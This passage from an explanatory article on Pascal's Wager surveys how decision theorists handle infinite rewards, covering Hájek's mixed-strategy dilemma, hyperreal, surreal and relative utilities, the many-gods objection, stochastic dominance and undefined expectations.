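Hájek's own version is weak because the reward has to grow with the scepticism of the audience. If somebody puts the chance that God exists at one in a trillion, salvation must be worth nearly five trillion, and the table gives that person no reason to value it so highly. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* objects that all such repairs depend on the exact probability and utility chosen, and that nothing favors one choice over another. This objection is fair to the finite version, and to the surreal version once infinitesimal probabilities are allowed, but too harsh on the two-part and long-run average versions, which recommend wagering for God at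 any positive probability.

### The dilemma

Hájek accepts that all four arguments are valid, but he objects that none of them makes salvation the best thing possible, as he thinks Pascal believed it was.

| Value of salvation | After adding 1 | After halving |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| ω | ω + 1 | ω/2 |
| Long-run average of 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 5,000,000 | 5,000,001 | 2,500,000 |

If the value of salvation is reflexive under both addition and multiplication, as ∞ is, mixed strategies have the same expected utility as wagering outright and the argument is invalid. If it is reflexive under neither, the argument is valid, but something better than salvation is conceivable. If salvation is worth ω, for example, a reward of ω² would be infinitely better than salvation, just as salvation is infinitely better than earthly pleasure, and ω³ would be infinitely better again.

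Hájek admits that the two-part version is less vulnerable to his dilemma, because salvation already has the maximum heavenly value and extra earthly value would improve it only trivially. But he argues that God could have created a third kind of value that outranks the heavenly kind. This is the weakest application of the dilemma, since writing down a third number does not show that there is any good for it to measure.

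Hájek also asks why God would give a reward worth ω when he could give one worth ω + 1. Herzberg answers that the choice of number is no more arbitrary than the choice of unit on any utility scale. That explains why we may write ω or 2ω for the same reward, but not why God would not give a larger one.

Pascal seems to need a value that stays the same when something is added to it but shrinks when halved. Hájek calls this "seemingly impossible", given how closely multiplication is related to repeated addition. Herzberg, however, constructs such a value on a scale that contains the real numbers, a top value I for salvation, and a fraction qI for every probability q between 0 and 1. Adding a real number to I or to any of its fractions leaves it unchanged, but a larger fraction is always greater than a smaller one. The sum I + I is undefined on this scale, so multiplying I cannot be treated as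 repeated addition.

In the example, wagering for God is worth I/10, the coin toss I/20 and wagering against God 9. These values put the three options in the right order, and I + 1 = I. So Hájek was wrong if he meant that no consistent scale could combine the two properties.

Whenever there is some chance of salvation, the scale ranks acts by that chance alone, which is Schlesinger's tie-breaking rule in numerical form. So two acts with the same chance of salvation tie, even if one brings a happy life on earth and the other a wretched one. Herzberg's theorem justifying the scale also assumes that the agent is indifferent among all outcomes except salvation, but the person in the example prefers 10 to 5. Bartha claims to escape the dilemma by measuring utilities as ratios instead.

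### Whether salvation must be the best possible thing

The other way to escape is to question the theology. Hájek considers a limit on how much happiness a human being can enjoy. If the limit is f, a God who offers f has given as much as anyone could appreciate. A one-half chance of f is worth only f/2, so the coin toss remains worse than wagering outright. The limit could equally be ω or a long-run average of 1.

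Hájek answers that God could have created people with higher and higher limits, so salvation under the actual limit still falls short of "gaining everything".

This answer sets a stricter requirement than his own reading of Pascal, which requires only that salvation be the best thing possible for a person. A limit on human happiness is enough to meet that requirement. The objection that God might have made you capable of greater happiness is about what would be best for a different sort of creature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar reply from Michael Rota, that salvation may be the best thing possible for humans as they actually are, even if we can conceive of greater goods.

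Wenmackers argues that a larger number on the utility scale need not correspond to any state a person could be in. An exam marked out of 100 has a best possible result even though there are numbers greater than 100. To show that salvation worth ω is not the best thing possible, Hájek would have to show that a reward worth ω + 1 is possible, which does not follow from the existence of the number ω + 1.

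In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers hold, like Jeffrey, that anyone should prefer a large chance of endless happiness to a tiny one. They find this much more plausible than Pascal's claim that salvation is the best possible thing, so if the two conflict, they would drop Pascal's claim. In their view, Hájek has found a problem for Pascal's theology, not for the reformulated wager.

Their own version compares finite happiness per period over longer and longer times. It gives up Pascal's theology and some of his conclusion. In a worked example with eight worldviews, an agent who gives Islam a 3 per cent chance and Christianity 1 per cent should choose Islam.

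Pascal's theology may allow the value of salvation to be increased, contrary to Hájek's reading. Herzberg points out that many Christians, including Roman Catholics, believe in a hierarchy in heaven, where some of the saved receive more than others. A saved person might also be happier if the people they love were saved too.

Against all this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Pascal's remark about unity and infinity. The remark counts against attributing a surreal or finite wager to Pascal, but it gives a modern unbeliever no reason to ignore such a wager, since someone deciding how to live doesn't need to settle what Pascal meant.

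Hájek has since suggested a version that keeps salvation at ∞ and sets damnation at −∞. A coin toss then carries some chance of each, so its expectation is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, and it no longer ties with wagering outright. Hájek and Jackson observe that this conflicts with Pascal's remark about God's justice to the outcast. The version also requires the agent to be certain of keeping to the religious life. An agent who admits a small chance of lapsing before death also faces some chance of damnation, which makes the expected utility of wagering outright undefined too.

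## Later ways of ranking infinite prospects

One can add a rule for choosing between infinite expectations instead of replacing ∞ with another number. In 1994, Schlesinger proposed a tie-breaking rule that favors the act with the greatest chance of salvation, which is outright wagering. Joshua Golding proposed nearly the same rule that year.

Sorensen objected that Schlesinger's rule was ad hoc. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the complaint is that axioms about preference support maximizing expected utility, but Schlesinger offered no such support for his rule.

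### Relative utilities

Bartha tries to supply the missing support. He keeps the usual axioms except continuity and shows that the better-chances axiom follows from the others. One of these is the better-prizes axiom, under which replacing a prize in a gamble with a better one improves the gamble. Applied to the wager, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Salvation for certain is better than a coin toss between salvation and an ordinary life.
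2. So a 1/10 chance of salvation is better than a 1/10 chance of that coin toss, if the agent otherwise gets an ordinary life in both cases.
3. A 1/10 chance of the coin toss amounts to a 1/20 chance of salvation.
4. So a 1/10 chance of salvation is better than a 1/20 chance.

No step uses continuity or assigns salvation a number. Someone who values salvation at ∞ must reject the first step, because half of ∞ is ∞. This is a serious drawback of keeping ∞, and it makes Schlesinger's rule look much less ad hoc.

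Bartha then needs a measure of value that fits these preferences. He uses relative utility, which compares two outcomes by their distances from a base point Z that is no better than either:

U(A, B; Z) = (U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z))

In the running example, let Z be the worst outcome, with utility f1 = 0. A worldly life worth 10 then has a utility of (10 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 2 relative to a religious life worth 5. Doubling every utility and adding 30 turns 0, 5 and 10 into 30, 40 and 50, but the ratio is still (50 − 30)/(40 − 30) = 2.

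The formula breaks down if U(A) and U(B) are both infinite, so Bartha defines the general case through preferences. If B is better than A, the utility of A relative to B is the probability of B at which a gamble between B and Z changes from worse than A to better. If A is a worldly life and B is salvation, that probability is 0, since Pascal's wagerer prefers any chance of salvation to a worldly life. Conversely, the utility of salvation relative to a worldly life is 1/0, which Bartha sets equal to ∞, where ∞ only represents a preference about gambles.

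Bartha proves that the relative utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its prizes' relative utilities. He also proves that a best act must have the greatest expected utility relative to the best outcome, which in Pascal's wager is salvation.

| | God exists (p = 1/10) | God does not exist (9/10) | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1 | 0 | 1/10 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 0 | 1/20 |
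| Wager against God | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking depends on using salvation as the standard of comparison. Relative to a worldly life worth 10, outright wagering and the coin toss both score ∞, so they tie again. Relative to salvation, however, every earthly outcome scores 0, so two acts with the same chance of salvation tie even if one brings a much happier life on earth. Bartha treats the test as a first stage and breaks some ties with a second comparison among the acts that remain.

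To escape Hájek's dilemma, salvation needs a value that shrinks when halved but does not grow when something is added. Halving salvation lowers its score from 1 to 1/2. Adding a unit leaves its value relative to any earthly good at ∞, because ∞ + 1 = ∞. The agent may still prefer salvation with an extra dollar to salvation alone, but the two have a relative utility of 1 if the agent would not accept even the slightest extra risk of an earthly fate to get that dollar.

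So Bartha meets both arithmetical demands. Hájek's deeper complaint was that something better than salvation remained conceivable, and relative utilities do not rule that out. Bartha discusses a "deluxe salvation" that could be infinitely better than ordinary salvation. He replies that one can consistently suppose salvation to be the best outcome. That is true, but a defender of surreal utilities can suppose the same.

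Bartha's approach also limits whom the wager can persuade. Pascal argued that because salvation is infinitely valuable, one should give up worldly pleasures for a chance of it. For Bartha, valuing salvation infinitely already means preferring any chance of it to those pleasures, so he accepts that the argument cannot persuade someone who lacks that preference.

### Hyperreal and surreal expected utility

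Herzberg, whose hyperreal theorem keeps a single number for each outcome, also gives a general formula for the advantage of outright wagering. If salvation is worth an infinite hyperreal I, outright wagering beats a mixed strategy with chance q by:

p(1 − q)(I − f1) + (1 − p)(1 − q)(f2 − f3)

With a fair coin, the gap in the example is I/20 − 2.25, the same as on the surreal scale. Herzberg thinks Hájek's own proof of this ranking tacitly assumed that a religious life is better than a worldly one even if God does not exist. The formula shows that the ranking holds without that assumption, which is false in the example because f2 is 5 and f3 is 10.

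Herzberg wrote in 2011 that he did not see how to prove a matching theorem for surreal utilities. Chen and Rubio proved one in *Surreal Decisions* (2020) for problems with finitely many possible states. Their axioms resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's, except that the probabilities can be surreal numbers, including infinitesimals. An agent satisfies the axioms exactly when some assignment of surreal utilities represents the agent as maximizing expected utility.

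The proof gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability of the best outcome at which a gamble between the best and the worst is as good as that outcome. If salvation is the best outcome and getting nothing is the worst, a dollar might have a utility of 1/ω. Multiplying every utility by ω then makes a dollar worth 1 and salvation worth ω.

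This answers McClennen's complaint for anyone whose preferences fit the axioms. It doesn't show that a rational person must value salvation infinitely, and it assumes that the agent can compare gambles with infinitesimal chances, which few people have considered. As in Hájek's surreal version, pure strategies beat mixed ones because half of ω is less than ω.

Chen and Rubio also explain why a large finite reward cannot fully replace an infinite one. In their example, Theresa assigns a probability of .6 to the god Odin and .4 to the god Ra, who offer the same salvation. She values every dollar equally, but no sum would persuade her to follow Ra instead. If salvation were worth a million dollars to her, any bribe over $200,000 should persuade her. If it is worth ω, switching would lose her .2ω in expected value, which no finite sum can match. However, they concede that a bribe could work if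 the probabilities differed by a small enough infinitesimal, so their theory cannot represent someone who would refuse even then.

Like Wenmackers, they answer Hájek's dilemma by denying that a larger number must stand for a better reward. The numbers only represent an agent's preferences, and one could equally assign a utility of ω to an apple and ω² to salvation.

### Many possible gods

Pascal's table has only one god. If several gods each promise an infinite reward to their own followers, following any of them has an expected utility of ∞. This objection goes back at least to Denis Diderot in 1746 and has the same structure as the problem of the coin toss. Bartha's method breaks both ties by favoring the act with the greatest chance of an infinite reward, so if the rewards are equal, the agent should follow the god they think most probable.

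Chen and Rubio work through a more complicated case. Zeus saves his followers and damns everyone else, Athena saves everybody, and Apollo saves atheists and damns everyone else. Salvation is worth ω and damnation −ω, and if there is no god, everyone gets 100. The columns below show two sets of probabilities for Zeus, Athena, Apollo and no god, in that order.

| | .5, .3, .1, .1 | .1, .2, .2, .5 |
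|---|---|---|
| Follow Zeus | .7ω + 10 | .1ω + 50 |
| Be an atheist | −.1ω + 10 | .3ω + 50 |
| Follow Athena or Apollo | −.3ω + 10 | −.1ω + 50 |

The first agent should follow Zeus and the second should be an atheist. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager is mathematically coherent but fails to do what Pascal wanted, which was to give a reason to be religious that did not depend on how probable God was. With several gods, the best choice depends on how probable each one is.

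The most probable god is not always the best bet. In another of their examples, good followers get ω² and bad ones only ω. An agent gives Zeus a probability of .6 and Athena .4, but expects to be a bad follower of Zeus and a good follower of Athena. Following Zeus gives a .1 chance of ω² and following Athena gives a .3 chance, so the agent should follow Athena.

Probability matters even less when one god offers a larger order of infinity than all the others. If Apollo's reward to atheists is large enough, the first agent should become an atheist even though Apollo has a probability of only .1, and the same would be true at one in a billion. The agent can avoid this conclusion only by giving Apollo an infinitesimal probability. Pascal's original difficulty therefore returns with higher orders of infinity, since anyone can describe a god who offers a larger reward.

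Bartha offers another way out, the Parallax Postulate. Under this postulate, if an outcome already looks infinitely good from the base point, the agent will not risk falling back to the base point for something even better. Regular and deluxe salvation then have a relative utility of 1 when measured from an earthly life, so a god with probability 1/10 who offers the regular kind beats a god with probability 1/1,000 who offers the deluxe kind. Bartha considers the postulate prudent but not compulsory.

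The postulate has a strange effect when some gods threaten damnation. Suppose a harsh god, who exists with probability 1/10, saves its followers and damns everyone else. A kind god, who exists with probability 1/2, saves its followers and leaves everyone else with an ordinary life. Damnation is now the worst outcome, so Bartha makes it the base point, and by the postulate every other outcome scores 1. Following the harsh god scores 1, while following the kind god scores 9/10 because it carries a 1/10 risk of damnation. Following the harsh god would score higher at any positive probability that it exists.

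On the surreal scale, with damnation at −ω, following the harsh god is worth about .1ω and following the kind god about .5ω − .1ω = .4ω, so following the kind god is better. Bartha's method gives the same answer without the postulate, if the agent values salvation infinitely more than an ordinary life even when the alternative is damnation. The choice between the gods therefore depends on how the agent weighs a hope of heaven against a fear of hell, which the axioms do not determine.

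### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, does without expected utilities altogether. One option stochastically dominates another if it meets two conditions:

- For every possible payoff, it gives at least as great a chance of doing that well or better.
- For some payoff, it gives a strictly greater chance of doing that well or better.

Nearly all decision theorists would accept that a rational agent avoids dominated options. Tarsney more boldly proposes that rationality requires nothing else when someone chooses under uncertainty.

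Suppose one option gives a .01 chance of salvation and another a .1 chance, each with a payoff of 10 otherwise. Both have infinite expected utility. Both also guarantee at least 10, but the second gives a greater chance of salvation, so it dominates and the agent must choose it.

Suppose the agent can have 10 for certain, or a .01 chance of salvation with 9 otherwise. The gamble gives the greater chance of salvation but only a .01 chance of getting at least 10. Neither option dominates, so the agent may refuse the gamble. If the gamble paid 10 instead of 9 when it failed, it would dominate the certain 10, and the agent would have to accept it.

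Tarsney presents this as a simple reply to the mixed-strategy objection, but the reply depends on the cost of a religious life. In the running example that life costs 5 if God does not exist, and the chances are:

| | At least 5 | At least 10 | Salvation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1 | .1 | .1 |
| Toss a coin | .95 | .5 | .05 |
| Wager against God | .9 | .9 | 0 |

No option scores at least as high as another in every column, so none dominates and the agent may choose any of the three. If a religious life were also worth 10, outright wagering would dominate the other two.

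This changes when the agent is uncertain about good and bad things that do not depend on the choice. Tarsney adds this background uncertainty to each option's payoff. In one of his calculations, the background follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and sharply peaked, with a scale of 1,000. A .01 chance of salvation, with nothing otherwise, then dominates any certain payoff up to slightly more than 10. Small certain gains matter less because the background could easily outweigh them.

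The same background would make outright wagering dominate both alternatives in the running example. But if the chance of salvation were one in a million, the agent would be required to give up at most about a thousandth of a unit for it. So Tarsney can require the wager when God's existence is fairly probable and the sacrifice is small, and permit refusal when the chance is tiny. This result is sensible, but Pascal wanted a conclusion that holds at every positive probability.

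### Infinite punishment and undefined expectations

Stochastic dominance can also rank some options that have no expected utility. Tarsney compares an option with a .09 chance of infinite punishment and a .01 chance of infinite reward with another that reverses those chances. Neither has a defined expected utility, but the second stochastically dominates the first.

In 2018, Hájek reviewed twelve valid reformulations of the wager, some of which change the decision table and others the decision rule. Undefined expectations are central to one of them, which sets the utility of damnation at −∞ and keeps salvation at ∞, so that nothing can be better than salvation. In the running example, wagering for God then has an expectation of ∞, wagering against God has an expectation of −∞, and the coin toss has no defined expectation.

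Hájek's 2024 argument against the original wager also raises a problem for this version. As Hájek and Jackson report it, someone who is still deliberating may give some probability to eventually wagering for God. Deliberating then already has infinite expected utility, so the person seems to have no reason to stop. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, hold that people cannot rationally assign probabilities to their own choices while they are making them. If so, the expected utility of deliberating is undefined.

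Hájek rejects that view but argues that it would not help Pascal. Nothing is greater or less than an undefined quantity, so the infinite expectation of wagering for God does not exceed the undefined expectation of deliberating.

The same point counts against the −∞ version, because there the coin toss is the act with an undefined expectation. Whether outright wagering is still required depends on what maximizing means:

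- If the agent must choose an act whose expectation is at least as great as every alternative's, no act qualifies. Outright wagering is not at least as good as the coin toss.
- If the agent may choose any act that no alternative exceeds, outright wagering and the coin toss both qualify.
- If the agent may ignore acts with undefined expectations, only outright wagering qualifies.

The −∞ version is valid only on the third reading, which is hard to defend. Suppose someone can choose between an ordinary life worth 9 and a gamble with a 99.9999 per cent chance of heaven and a 0.0001 per cent chance of hell. The gamble has no defined expectation, so under the rule they should ignore it and take the ordinary life.

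Even the third reading fails if the agent might lapse and be damned for it. With a 1 per cent chance of lapsing, taking up the religious life carries a .099 chance of salvation and a .001 chance of damnation, so its expectation is undefined too. If people who decline might convert later, the expectation of declining is also undefined, and the −∞ version cannot rank any of these acts.

Replacing ∞ and −∞ with ω and −ω restores the ranking. Taking up the religious life is worth about .098ω. If people who decline never convert, the coin toss is worth about −.001ω and wagering against is worth about −.1ω. But salvation was kept at ∞ so that adding something to it would not change its value, and adding something to ω does change its value.

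A defender could say that someone who lapses never wagered for God, since Hájek defines wagering as keeping to the religious life until death. That definition keeps damnation out of the top row of the table, but it also means that nobody can be sure today that they are performing the act in that row. In discussing Schlesinger's rule, Hájek and Jackson similarly ask whether the agent's real options are wagering for God, trying to, or intending to. If a person can only try, and might fail, trying has an undefined expectation in the version that gives damnation a utility of −∞.
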